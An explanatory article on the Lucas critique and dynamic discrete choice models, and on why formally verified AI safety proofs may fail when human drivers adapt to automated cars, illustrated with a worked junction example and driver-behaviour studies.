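# Structural models of human choice in formally verified world models

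## Why do fitted models of people fail when an AI system changes its behaviour?

A structural model of human choice is a mathematical model that computes people's behaviour from what they want, what they believe and what constrains them. Economists use such models to predict how people will respond to an untried policy, such as a new tax. Researchers in AI safety also need to predict how people will respond to change. Some of them want AI systems to come with a mathematical proof of safety. Such a proof holds only for the world as described, and the description often has to include people, such as the drivers around an automated car. Because people respond to what an AI system does, a description that fits their behaviour today may be wrong soon after the system starts to behave differently, and the proof would then no longer apply to the real world.

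### What a safety proof assumes about people

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that aim at such proofs. The paper argues against relying on tests alone because testers miss things. ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day. A guaranteed safe system adds three components to the AI system. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that produces a checkable proof that the specification holds in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails.

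The guarantee therefore reaches the real world only as far as the world model matches it, and the definition makes a heavy demand on that model. It has to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification. Where feasible it should also over-approximate them, which means allowing everything that can really happen and possibly more. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

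| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose inner workings are opaque |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test against models they wrote themselves |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
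| 4 | Models of real phenomena, with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

The paper accepts that the world model will often have to include human behaviour, but doubts that a model of people can be both interpretable and highly accurate, since a model that good would amount to artificial general intelligence. It suggests keeping the model interpretable and representing people nondeterministically, as a set of possible behaviours with no probabilities attached. The proof must then cover every behaviour in the set. The paper also lets designers combine models of differing rigour, with rigorous models of a car's sensors and weaker ones of its dealings with society. Yet its sketch of a safe automated car includes models of humans "and their preferences and objectives", which are close to what an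 economist would call structural models.

A world model can hardly leave people out. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, objects that discussions of world models focus on physics, although AI's unforeseen consequences affect the social world as much as the physical one. A guardrail meant to veto harmful outputs has to forecast effects on both.

Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of how a change in human behaviour alone can undermine a safety argument. Suppose an automated car drives a million miles without its test driver having to step in. An engineer may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. If human drivers then get used to automated cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the conclusion may no longer hold, even though the car hasn't changed. The paper presents this as a weakness of testing, but a proof has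 the same weakness if its world model is fitted to human behaviour from those million miles.

### A driver at a junction

A simple example with invented numbers shows the failure precisely. A driver waiting on a side road decides whether to pull out in front of a car approaching on the main road. At first, humans drive all the approaching cars and give way half the time, and 11.9% of waiting drivers pull out.

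An analyst who watches this junction can fit a decision rule, which describes what a person does in each situation but not why. Here the rule is that a waiting driver pulls out with probability 0.119. This describes the traffic very well, and after a million independent encounters the estimated probability would have a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points.

An automated car then arrives whose AI policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions in each situation, is always to give way. The fitted rule still predicts that 11.9% of drivers will pull out, because it does not include the approaching car's probability of giving way. The analyst cannot fix the rule by adding that probability as a variable, since it was one half throughout the data. Another million encounters of the same kind would make the old estimate more precise but would not help predict the new share. More drivers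 will probably pull out once they learn that the car always stops, and the safety case depends on whether the share rises to 15% or to 80%.

Suppose the specification limits the automated car to braking for drivers who pull out in front of it in at most 20% of encounters, because the car behind may hit it each time it brakes. *Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (Peng Liu, 2022) cites a count in which rear-end collisions made up more than 60% of automated cars' crashes. The verifier assumes that drivers pull out in 11.9% of encounters, finds this below the limit and issues a proof. If 40% of drivers in fact pull out, the car will violate its specification even though every step of the proof is correct.

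Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the world model. They note that if the chance of an error is at most ε in each of n steps, a specification proved in the model should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps. But someone has to supply ε, and the junction rule's good fit to past traffic doesn't help them choose it. The new AI policy introduces a systematic error, which affects every encounter at the junction in which the waiting driver knows what the car will do.

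### The Lucas critique

Economists know this failure as the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, attacked the way governments and their advisers used the large statistical models of the day. Those models described the economy by a state *y* (incomes, prices, employment), policy variables *x* such as tax rates, and random shocks ε. A function *F* with parameters θ gave the next state:

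y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

The parameters θ summarised behaviour, such as how much households spend out of an extra dollar. Economists estimated θ from past data, put in a different path for *x*, and predicted the effects of the new policy. These predictions are meaningful only if θ is policy-invariant, meaning that it stays the same when the policy changes.

Lucas argued that economic theory gives every reason to expect the opposite. Behind θ stand the decision rules of households and firms. Those rules are the best choices people can make given some view of the future, and the future includes what the government will do. A change in the government's way of acting changes the view, and with it the rule. Lucas therefore replaced the single equation with two:

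x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

Here λ stands for the parameters of the policy rule, and η for disturbances in carrying it out. A change in λ alters both the taxes or interest rates that people face and the behavioural parameters θ(λ) with which they respond. The older method captured only the first effect. In the junction example, λ is the probability that the approaching car gives way, and θ(λ) is the share of waiting drivers who pull out. The analyst has measured θ(0.5) = 0.119, but the verifier needs θ(1).

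Lucas's example of the investment tax credit, which lets firms deduct part of the price of new machines from their tax, shows most clearly how large the second path can be. When the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effect of tax changes on investment, they implicitly assumed that firms took every change to be permanent. But a credit meant to fight recessions is temporary by design, and a firm that expects it to end next year has a strong reason to buy its machines now. Lucas let the credit switch on and off at random, with probabilities known to the firms. If the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, introducing it raises investment by about 4.5 times the standard estimate. If it comes often and never lasts, the factor is about seven. Both calculations use the same firms, technology and size of credit, and differ only in the rule that governs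 the credit. The model is stylised and has firms adjust within a single year, and Lucas expected slower adjustment to shrink the factor of 4.5 somewhat.

Lucas thought that fitted models forecast well over short horizons when they were corrected often, but he argued that this success is no evidence about untried policies. The same limit applies to a common test in AI. Suppose a developer fits a model of drivers to half of the recorded traffic and checks it on the other half. Both halves were recorded under the same AI policy, so even a perfect score does not show how drivers would respond to a different one.

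Lucas argued that refitting the model as behaviour drifts is not enough. Some policies change behaviour at once, as when people treat an explicitly temporary tax surcharge differently from a permanent one. Where behaviour changes slowly, the damage comes later but still counts. Run-time monitors, which Dalrymple and colleagues propose for automated cars, have a similar limit. They check during operation whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and trigger a backup if they do not. This can contain the harm from a broken assumption, but a proof completed before the car goes on the road still requires someone to predict how drivers will respond.

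The argument predates Lucas's 1976 paper. Ragnar Frisch set out its logic in 1938, and Trygve Haavelmo discussed it in 1944. Haavelmo compared a fitted relation to a measured link between a car's throttle and its top speed on a flat, dry road, which is accurate but liable to break down as soon as any working part of the car changes. Lucas credits Jacob Marschak's 1953 essay on measurement for policy and work by Jan Tinbergen with anticipating most of the criticisms. The 1976 paper added the worked cases and the conclusion that simulations with the leading models of the time could offer no useful information about alternative policies.

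Some economists dispute that conclusion. Keynesian economists doubted that shifts in people's decision rules explained why unemployment and inflation rose together in the 1970s, and tried to test whether such shifts had occurred. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, argue that Lucas overstated a valid point. They argue that his critique made it seem impossible to estimate how policy affects the economy whenever policy also reacts to the economy. Control engineers had tools for estimating such systems and for choosing policies that tolerate uncertain parameters, but Chatelain and Ralf argue that macroeconomists therefore neglected those tools for more than a decade. They add that building a model from individual choices does not by itself solve the problem.

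These objections affect how far to take the critique, but they don't refute its central step, which is that θ may depend on λ and data from one value of λ cannot show how. Whether the dependence is strong enough to matter has to be settled case by case. A forecaster can ignore a weak dependence and lose little accuracy, but a verifier needs a bound on the dependence before ignoring it.

Lucas also argued that people's responses to a new policy become predictable only when they understand the rule behind it, a condition that writers on the subject often omit. If a government changes policy without announcing or explaining a pattern, people learn of the change gradually and partly mistake it for noise. Lucas expected their behaviour to shift in ways that no economist could forecast. He therefore concluded that policy makers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into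 their confidence". In the junction example, θ(1) is the response of drivers who know that the car always gives way, and drivers who have never heard of the car may respond differently.

### What drivers do around automated cars

The evidence behind the lapsing safety record is a survey of 998 drivers, 495 in China and 503 in South Korea, reported in *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020). Each driver read traffic situations covering eleven aggressive acts, such as overtaking a slow car on the wrong side, and rated on a ten-point scale how likely they were to commit each one. Some read about a car with a human driver, and the rest about an automated car. The drivers reported a greater intention to bully the automated car. Their general attitudes to automated cars explained almost none of their intention to bully them (the correlation was −0.087).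 Liu and colleagues suggest other reasons, including that aggression is less risky when the other car is a cautious machine.

The survey only partly supports the lapsing record. It recorded what people said they would do, and it compared two kinds of opponent at one moment, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues cite it as evidence that behaviour changes as drivers get used to automated cars. The difference also doesn't extend to all behaviour on the road. When Liu's group later asked about courtesy and patience in nine everyday situations, drivers reported much the same intentions towards both kinds of car.

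*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports a Dutch field test in which a professional driver took a Toyota Prius down a straight road at 40 km/h towards a waiting participant. The participant lowered a hand at the last moment he would still merge in front of it. The Prius looked ordinary on some runs and carried a fake laser scanner and a "Self-driving" sticker on others. The same person drove it in the same way each time, yet the 18 participants, all men, accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the supposedly automated car. Partway through, some of them read that the car avoided risks and could predict other road users accurately, and their average gap then fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. Participants who instead read that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings showed no significant change. The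 sample is small and nobody actually pulled out, but the design isolates the effect at issue in the Lucas critique. Changing what drivers believed about the car shifted their decision rule, even though the car's behaviour stayed the same.

*Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* (Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025) analyses the decisions of 95 people in a driving simulator. They drove along a motorway and a regional road, then had to enter a main road from a stop sign, into gaps of three to ten seconds. In the mixed traffic, half the cars were automated, and in some drives yellow paint identified them. The result partly conflicts with the Dutch field test. When the automated cars were recognisable and followed other traffic fairly closely, drivers were on the whole less willing to pull out in front of them than in front of human-driven cars, although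 the difference was significant only at the 90% confidence level. For an anxious driver on a first drive, the estimated equation gives a chance of entering a four-second gap of about 9% ahead of a human-driven car and 3% ahead of an automated one. For gaps longer than about seven seconds, the estimated chance is higher ahead of the automated car.

In the same study, Reddy and colleagues then did what the junction analyst does and applied the decision rule they had estimated in all-human traffic to a traffic simulation with automated cars. They compared the outcome with that of the rules they had estimated in mixed traffic. Ignoring the drivers' adaptation understated delays on the side road by up to 75%. The comparison covers only simulated traffic at a single junction, but it estimates how large the error can be when an old rule is applied to new conditions.

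Drivers may have grown bolder in one experiment and warier in the other partly because of what they had been told. In the field test, participants who read that the car drove very safely accepted smaller gaps in front of it than they had before. In a simulator study of 17 drivers in Germany, which both Delft papers review, Trende and colleagues (2019) told participants that automated cars drove so as to avoid collisions. Under time pressure, those participants also took gaps in front of the automated cars more readily. The 95 drivers in the later simulator study were told nothing about how the yellow cars would behave and had to form their own view on the way to the junction. This fits Lucas's condition about understanding the rule, but the experiments differ in many other ways, including whether anybody had to move the car.

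Findings on real robotaxis also conflict. Reddy and colleagues review several analyses of data released by the American company Waymo on how people drive around its robotaxis. Wen and colleagues (2022) found that human drivers followed the robotaxis at shorter time gaps than they followed other cars. Chunxi and colleagues (2022), using the same data, found longer gaps. At traffic lights, people stopped an average of 1.73 metres behind a robotaxi, against 2.77 metres behind a human-driven car. All of these analyses found that people drive differently around robotaxis, but the direction of the difference varies between analyses. None of them covers drivers pulling out of a side road.

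A safety engineer therefore cannot add a margin to the old figure and assume the result is conservative. Whether the figure rises or falls seems to depend on the manoeuvre, how the automated car drives and what people believe about it. Wang, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Analysis of bullying behavior by human-driven vehicles toward automated vehicles*, complain that most research still catalogues the outward forms of such behaviour and says little about the psychology that produces it. A structural model is an attempt to describe that psychology as preferences, beliefs and constraints from which the behaviour follows. At the junction, it would have to predict the figure for a car that always gives way, using data from drivers who have only met cars that give way half the time.

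## How does a structural model derive people's response to a new policy?

Economists make this kind of prediction with a dynamic discrete choice model. Most such models follow Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher had to decide whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. The choice is discrete because he picks from a short list of actions, and dynamic because his choice now affects the choices he will face later.

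### The parts of the model

The state, s, is everything about the present situation that affects the choice. For Zurcher it is the mileage since the bus last got a new engine, which Rust divided into 90 bands of 5,000 miles. The action, a, is to keep the engine or replace it.

The payoff, r(s, a), is what the person gains or loses straight away. Keeping an engine costs the month's maintenance plus whatever Zurcher thinks a breakdown would cost in lost goodwill. Rust expected this total to rise with mileage. Replacing the engine means paying for a rebuilt one plus the running costs of a fresh engine. Rust had no records of monthly running costs or breakdowns, so he inferred these costs from Zurcher's choices.

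The discount factor, β, is a number between 0 and 1 that weights next period's payoffs in today's decision. A person with a β of 0 ignores the future. Rust set β at 0.9999 a month, which makes Zurcher very patient.

The transition process, p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that state s′ follows when the person takes action a in state s. If Zurcher keeps an engine, its mileage stays in the same band or moves up by one or two bands. If he replaces it, the mileage count restarts from zero. His choice depends on what he believes these probabilities are. *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2007) follows the usual practice of assuming that people believe the true probabilities, an assumption economists call rational expectations.

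The last part is a set of random taste shocks, ε(a), one for each action, which the person knows when choosing but the analyst never sees. A shock might stand for a driver's report that the bus is running well, or for a month when all the service bays are full. Without the shocks, the model would predict that Zurcher replaces every engine at the same mileage, but he replaced them anywhere between 82,400 and 387,300 miles. Analysts had often dealt with such variation by adding an error term to the predicted choice. Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because it means assuming that a person chooses the best action and also that he departs from it at random. In Rust's model, Zurcher always takes the best action given what he knows, and his choices look random to the analyst because the analyst can't see the shocks.

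### From payoffs to choice probabilities

Zurcher cannot simply compare this month's costs, because a new engine lowers his costs for years. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, deals with this by defining the value of a situation in terms of the values of the situations that may follow it:

V(s, ε) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + ε(a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states. V(s′) is the value of being in state s′, averaged over the shocks that the person will face there but does not yet know. V appears on both sides of the equation, so a simple way to find it is to put any guess into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Each round cuts the largest error to at most β times what it was, so the guesses converge to a single solution. This is slow when β is near 1, and Rust used a faster method.

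Now write Q(s, a) for the value of an action apart from its current shock, so that Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′). Rust assumed that the shocks are independent of one another and follow an extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Two short formulas then follow, with payoffs measured in units of the shocks' scale:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

P(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

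The lower formula, called the logit formula, gives the choice probability, which is the share of people in state s who take action a. When there are only two actions, this share is 1/(1 + exp(−D)), where D is the value of a minus the value of the other action. Equal values give 50%, an advantage of 1 for a gives 73.1%, and a disadvantage of 2 gives 11.9%.

Machine learning researchers arrived at the same formulas through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats inverse reinforcement learning and dynamic discrete choice as one structural model. Randomness in choices has a different meaning in each framework. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the person in the economic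 model always picks the best action, whereas the agent in inverse reinforcement learning has a direct preference for mixing its actions. They doubt that people care about randomness for its own sake, but both interpretations give the same choice probabilities.

### Where the AI policy enters

What happens to a person who shares a road with an automated car depends partly on the car. Let κ(b | s, a) be the AI policy, meaning the probability that the AI system does b when the person does a in state s. The person's transition process then has two ingredients:

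p(s′ | s, a) = Σ κ(b | s, a) T(s′ | s, a, b)

The sum runs over the AI system's possible actions, and T describes what happens after the person and the AI system act. The AI policy is therefore part of the person's environment. It also affects the payoffs whenever the AI system's actions immediately benefit or harm the person.

Economists treat government policy in the same way. In one of Aguirregabiria and Mira's examples, a person decides each year whether to keep working or retire. The pension rules determine the income available at each retirement age, which is part of the payoffs, and how another year's earnings add to the pension, which is part of the transition process. Karlström, Palme and Svensson (2004) used such a model to simulate a three-year delay in retirement benefits.

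To predict people's response to a new AI policy, the analyst keeps the payoffs, the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks and T the same, replaces the old κ with the new one, and solves the Bellman equation again without using the old decision rule. The solution gives the counterfactual, which is what people would do under a policy that nobody has tried. In Lucas's notation, solving the model once for each λ gives the function θ(λ).

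Rust illustrated the advantage with the price of engines. Prices had hardly varied, so a regression of replacements on price could hardly have estimated the effect of price. The structural model predicts Zurcher's demand at any price, because the price is one of the payoffs. But the prediction depends on the model's assumptions, and two models that are hard to tell apart on past data can disagree about a new policy. Rust compared a version with β at 0.9999 with one in which Zurcher ignores the future. Both predict the same demand at the price he faced, but the short-sighted version predicts a much stronger response to price changes in either direction. For the buses in this comparison, the statistical evidence against the short-sighted version was borderline (a p-value of 0.053). It was stronger when Rust pooled all 104 buses.

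### The junction, solved

At the junction, a driver who pulls out gains g by getting away sooner, and loses c in a near miss if the approaching car does not give way. Let y be the chance, as the driver believes it, that the car gives way. Pulling out is then worth g − c(1 − y) on average, and waiting is worth 0. Here the AI policy enters through the payoff, since the driver finds out at once what the car does. Suppose that g is 1 and c is 6, so that a near miss is six times as bad as a quick getaway is good. The logit formula gives the rest:

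| Believed chance that the car gives way (y) | Value of pulling out | Share of drivers who pull out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% |

The top row reproduces the traffic the analyst recorded. The bottom row gives the number the verifier needed, which is far above the specification's limit of 20%. With these payoffs, the number exceeds the limit once drivers believe that the car gives way more than about 60% of the time. The middle row could describe drivers who face the same AI policy as in the bottom row, a car that always gives way, but do not yet fully trust it.

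So far each encounter has stood alone, so the Bellman equation has not been needed. It is needed if a driver who waits will meet another car. With a delay that lowers utility by 0.114 and a discount factor β of 0.9 from one car to the next, waiting has a total value of zero in the old traffic, so 11.9% of drivers still pull out. If a single automated car, known always to give way, appears among human drivers, 73.1% pull out in front of it, because the next car will be an ordinary one and waiting is still worth zero. But when every car is automated and always gives way, a driver who waits will have an equally safe chance with the next car, so waiting also becomes more attractive. Solving the Bellman equation again gives a share of 28.7% pulling out per encounter.

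The driver's preferences and the car in front are the same in both cases, and only the cars behind that one differ. In the same way, Lucas's firms responded differently to temporary and permanent tax credits. An engineer who tested a single automated car in ordinary traffic would record 73.1%, which is the wrong figure for a fully automated road, although both figures are above the limit.

Part of the drop to 28.7% comes from assuming that the shocks are drawn afresh for every car. The modelled driver can wait for a moment when pulling out feels right, but a real driver who is in a hurry now will still be in a hurry when the next car comes. Rust tested the same assumption on his buses by checking whether last month's decision helped to predict this month's after accounting for mileage. He found no strong evidence that it did for the older 1975 buses, but it clearly did for the newer ones,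 possibly because some buses differed from others in lasting ways the model left out. Aguirregabiria and Mira describe models that relax the assumption by giving each person a permanent type, such as bold or cautious, which requires solving the model once for each type.

### When the AI system or other people respond

κ(b | s, a) already covers a fixed AI policy that reacts to the person in front of it, as when a car brakes for a driver who edges forward. The model needs another layer when people respond to one another, or when the AI policy itself changes with how people generally behave, for example because the developer retrains the system on recent traffic. One person's best decision rule then depends on everyone else's, so the analyst has to solve for all the rules together.

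The solution is an equilibrium, which is a set of decision rules, one for each party, in which every rule is the best response to the others and everyone's beliefs match what the others do. If the rules depend only on the current state, economists call it a Markov perfect equilibrium. Aguirregabiria and Mira describe it as a set of choice probabilities for all the parties that stays the same when each party responds to it in the best way. In the games they consider, at least one equilibrium always exists, but in general there are several.

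Suppose the developer reviews traffic at the junction every month. If more than half of waiting drivers pull out, the developer sets the cars to always give way, to avoid collisions. Otherwise, the cars give way half the time. Suppose drivers know the current setting and treat each encounter as a one-off. When the cars give way half the time, 11.9% of drivers pull out, so the developer keeps that setting. When the cars always give way, 73.1% pull out, so the developer keeps that setting too. Both outcomes are equilibria for the same drivers and developer, but the specification holds in only one of them, so a safety proof has to cover both or rule one out.

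In large populations, people respond to prices and totals more than to particular individuals. Keane and Wolpin (1997) modelled the career decisions of young American men and simulated a large college tuition subsidy while holding wages fixed. But a subsidy that works produces more graduates, which may lower graduate pay and weaken the incentive to go to college. The size of this feedback can only be known by solving for the equilibrium. Aguirregabiria and Mira report that Lee (2005) did this and found the feedback quite small in the United States.

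Denmark's tax on new cars is a more recent example. It has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little. As Rawat and Rust recount, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) used Danish drivers' behaviour under the existing tax to estimate their preferences, then recomputed the equilibrium in car ownership and trading under other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions. Rawat and Rust compare such simulations to crash tests because they show a policy's harm before it affects anyone.

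### Estimating the primitives

The payoffs at the junction are invented. In practice the analyst writes the payoffs as a formula with unknown parameters, and looks for the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable. The quantity to maximise is the likelihood. It multiplies together, over all the records, the probability of the action taken and the probability of the state that followed:

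L(θ) = Π P(a | s; θ) × p(s′ | s, a; θ)

θ stands for the primitives' parameters. Computing P for a given θ requires solving the Bellman equation, so Rust used two nested loops. The outer loop proposes values for θ, and the inner loop solves the model for those values and returns the likelihood. On the personal computer Rust used, each solution took about a minute and each evaluation of the likelihood took about four minutes. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of states.

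The model's estimates explained why Zurcher replaced the engines of the newer buses 57,600 miles earlier on average than those of the 1975 buses, even though the newer engines cost about 25% more to replace. According to the model, he perceived the monthly running costs of the newer buses as rising by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles, against $1.70 for the older ones. Rust showed Zurcher several curves of how the chance of replacement might rise with mileage, and Zurcher picked the ones that flatten out at 7% or 8% a month. Those curves came from the versions of the model that Rust preferred.

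Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, found a way to estimate the parameters without the inner loop. They proved that choice probabilities reveal the differences between the values of actions. With logit probabilities the relation is simple:

log [ P(a | s) / P(a′ | s) ] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

At the junction, the logarithm of 0.119/0.881 is −2, which is the value of pulling out in the old traffic. This one share is not enough to determine both g and c. In a dynamic problem, the value of an action also depends on what the person will do later, but the data show what people did in those later situations. The analyst can measure how often people made each choice in each state, use those frequencies to calculate the expected future payoffs, and estimate the parameters without solving the Bellman equation. Hotz and Miller used this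 method to study contraception and sterilisation among married couples, a problem that had too many states to solve repeatedly at the time. The method loses some precision because errors in the measured frequencies carry over into the estimates.

*Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (Bruneel-Zupanc, 2025) extends the shortcut to people who choose an action and an amount together, such as whether to work and how much to spend. In a simple test model, its method ran hundreds of times faster than the best alternative that solves the model in full. Inverse reinforcement learning has been applied at the largest scale. Its largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips.

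An analyst still has to solve the model for a new decision rule when the AI policy changes, because the frequencies used in the shortcut come from behaviour under the old policy. Hotz and Miller point out that the analyst can avoid this only if some other group already behaves as the people in question would under the new policy. For example, data on drivers in another city may be enough if those drivers have lived for years with cars that always give way and resemble the local drivers in every other respect.

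### What the prediction holds fixed

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, specify a dynamic discrete choice model by its available actions, possible states, discount factor, distribution of shocks, transition process and payoffs. They treat a counterfactual as a change in some of these while the rest stay fixed. At the junction, the analyst changes y and assumes that everything else is policy-invariant. The records cannot test that assumption because they all come from a single value of y.

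There is still a case for assuming that g and c stay fixed when the AI policy changes. The 11.9% share of drivers who pull out has to change if drivers care at all whether the approaching car will stop. The policy has no such direct link to the time a driver saves by pulling out (g) or the fright of a near miss (c). But g may still rise along with y, the probability that the car stops, if cutting in front of a machine feels less rude than cutting in front of a person. If g rose from 1 to 2, the share at y = 1 would be 88.1% instead of 73.1%. A change in c would not affect this share, because a driver who is certain that the car will stop expects no near miss.

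The assumed distribution of the shocks is even harder to justify. Christensen and Connault (2019) observe in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* that researchers usually choose it for ease of computation, and that economic theory seldom offers guidance. The choice affects both the estimated payoffs and the model's solution under the new policy. Suppose that, at the junction, the difference between the two shocks follows a normal distribution, a near miss is still six times as bad as a getaway is good, and the model still matches the observed 11.9%. The predicted share at y = 1 is then 72.2%, almost the same as before. For an assertive car that gives way only one time in five, however, the logit formula gives 2.2% and the normal distribution 1.3%. Christensen and Connault warn that counterfactual choice probabilities are especially sensitive to the assumed distribution when they concern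 rare events, as many safety specifications do.

Putting y = 1 into the model assumes that drivers' beliefs meet Lucas's condition, which is that people understand the new rule. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption even for an environment that people have known for years, and it is stronger still for a car that arrived last week. The model therefore gives the share of drivers who pull out once they have learned what the car does. To predict the share in the weeks before that, the analyst has to add an account of how y rises from 0.5 towards 1. The share passes the 20% limit early in that rise.

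## Can past behaviour reveal how people would respond to an untried policy?

The prediction that 73.1% of drivers would pull out in front of a car that always gives way assumed a gain g of 1 from getting away sooner and a loss c of 6 from a near miss. A real analyst would have to work both out from the old traffic, in which cars gave way half the time and 11.9% of drivers pulled out. That share implies that pulling out was worth −2, so the analyst has one equation, g − c/2 = −2, and two unknowns. Many pairs solve the equation, and they disagree about the new car:

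| Gain g | Loss c | Share pulling out in the old traffic | Share pulling out if the car always gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 11.9% | 73.1% |
| 0 | 4 | 11.9% | 50% |
| −1 | 2 | 11.9% | 26.9% |

A negative g describes drivers who would rather wait than cut in even when it is perfectly safe, perhaps because cutting in feels rude.

Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. The old traffic does not identify g, c or the prediction. The values that remain possible form the identified set. If the analyst assumes only that c is not negative, meaning that drivers don't enjoy near misses, then g can be anything from −2 upwards and the identified set for the new share runs from 11.9% up to 100%. The specification allowed at most 20%, so it holds if c is below about 1.2 and fails if c is higher.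 The old traffic does not show which is the case, even if drivers know exactly how often cars give way and choose sensibly given that knowledge.

### Why some payoffs always stay open

Dynamic models have a similar gap, and a counting argument shows its size. Kalouptsidi and colleagues credit the argument to Rust (1994) and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). A model with A actions and X states has AX payoffs. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so only A − 1 of them are independent, and the data supply (A − 1)X numbers. That leaves X payoffs undetermined. Rust's bus model has two actions and 90 mileage bands, so it has 180 payoffs but only 90 independent choice probabilities. The argument takes the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks as known, so an analyst has to assume those as well.

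The logit formulas show where the freedom lies. Rearranged, they express the payoffs in terms of behaviour:

r(s, a) = log P(a | s) + V(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The analyst can measure the choice probabilities P and the transition process p, and takes β as given, but cannot observe the values V. The analyst can assign any number to V in each state, and the formula will return payoffs that reproduce the recorded behaviour exactly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) state this as a theorem in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and credit it to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021).

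It follows that two sets of payoffs fit the same behaviour equally well when they differ by a term of the form

Φ(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

where Φ assigns any number to each state. Machine learning researchers call the addition of such a term potential shaping. It leaves choices unchanged because it works like an advance on later payoffs. In each period the person receives an extra Φ for the present state and gives up the discounted amount they can expect to receive for the next one. Over time the payments and deductions cancel, apart from the very first payment, which the person gets whatever they do.

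Past behaviour doesn't fully determine people's payoffs, so analysts usually fix the payoffs of one action in advance, often at zero in every state. The values they choose have no effect on some predictions but determine the answer for others.

### Which predictions the data can settle

An analyst can predict how people would respond to an untried policy without knowing their true payoffs, as long as every set of payoffs that fits their past behaviour gives the same prediction. Kalouptsidi and colleagues worked out when this holds for almost any change to a dynamic discrete choice model.

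If a city puts a known toll on one of the actions, the analyst subtracts that toll from every set of payoffs that fits past behaviour. The sets still differ only by potential shaping, which still cancels, so they all predict the same new behaviour. The same holds if a policy removes an action, provided the remaining actions lead to the same states as before.

A change in the transition process, by contrast, stops the payments and deductions from cancelling, because the deduction in the shaping term was calculated with the old probabilities and the person now reaches next period's states with new ones. The remainder acts like a real payoff. Its size depends on Φ, which the analyst picked arbitrarily, so two models that fitted past behaviour equally well now predict different behaviour.

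| Change | Do all payoffs that fit the old data predict the same new behaviour? |
|---|---|
| A payoff rises or falls by a known amount | Yes |
| People lose an action and the others work as before | Yes |
| Some payoffs rise or fall by a percentage | Only in special cases |
| People gain an action | Only if its payoff and transitions are suitable known mixtures of those of existing actions |
| The transition process changes | Only in special cases |

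Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014) and Norets and Tang (2014) had already proved the result for the transition process. To state the special cases exactly, let Fₐ be the matrix of transition probabilities after action a, let F_J be the matrix for some comparison action J, and mark the matrices under the new policy with a tilde. With I as the identity matrix, the old data identify the new behaviour only if, for every action a,

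(I − βF̃ₐ)(I − βF̃_J)⁻¹ = (I − βFₐ)(I − βF_J)⁻¹

An analyst can check this equation before estimating a single payoff, but there is seldom any reason for it to hold.

A new AI policy κ usually changes the transition process p(s′ | s, a), because κ is one of its two components. For example, a car that starts to brake for drivers who edge forward changes the consequences of edging forward. Data gathered under the old κ then generally do not determine how people will respond, however well the model fits. Old data may be enough when the new policy adds a known amount to a payoff. If a delivery company's scheduling system adds a fixed bonus for night shifts, past variation in pay can show how much an extra dollar matters to the couriers.

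The junction example fails for a related reason. A car that always gives way adds c/2 to the payoff from pulling out, but c is unknown. Kalouptsidi and colleagues require an added amount that the analyst can state without estimating the model.

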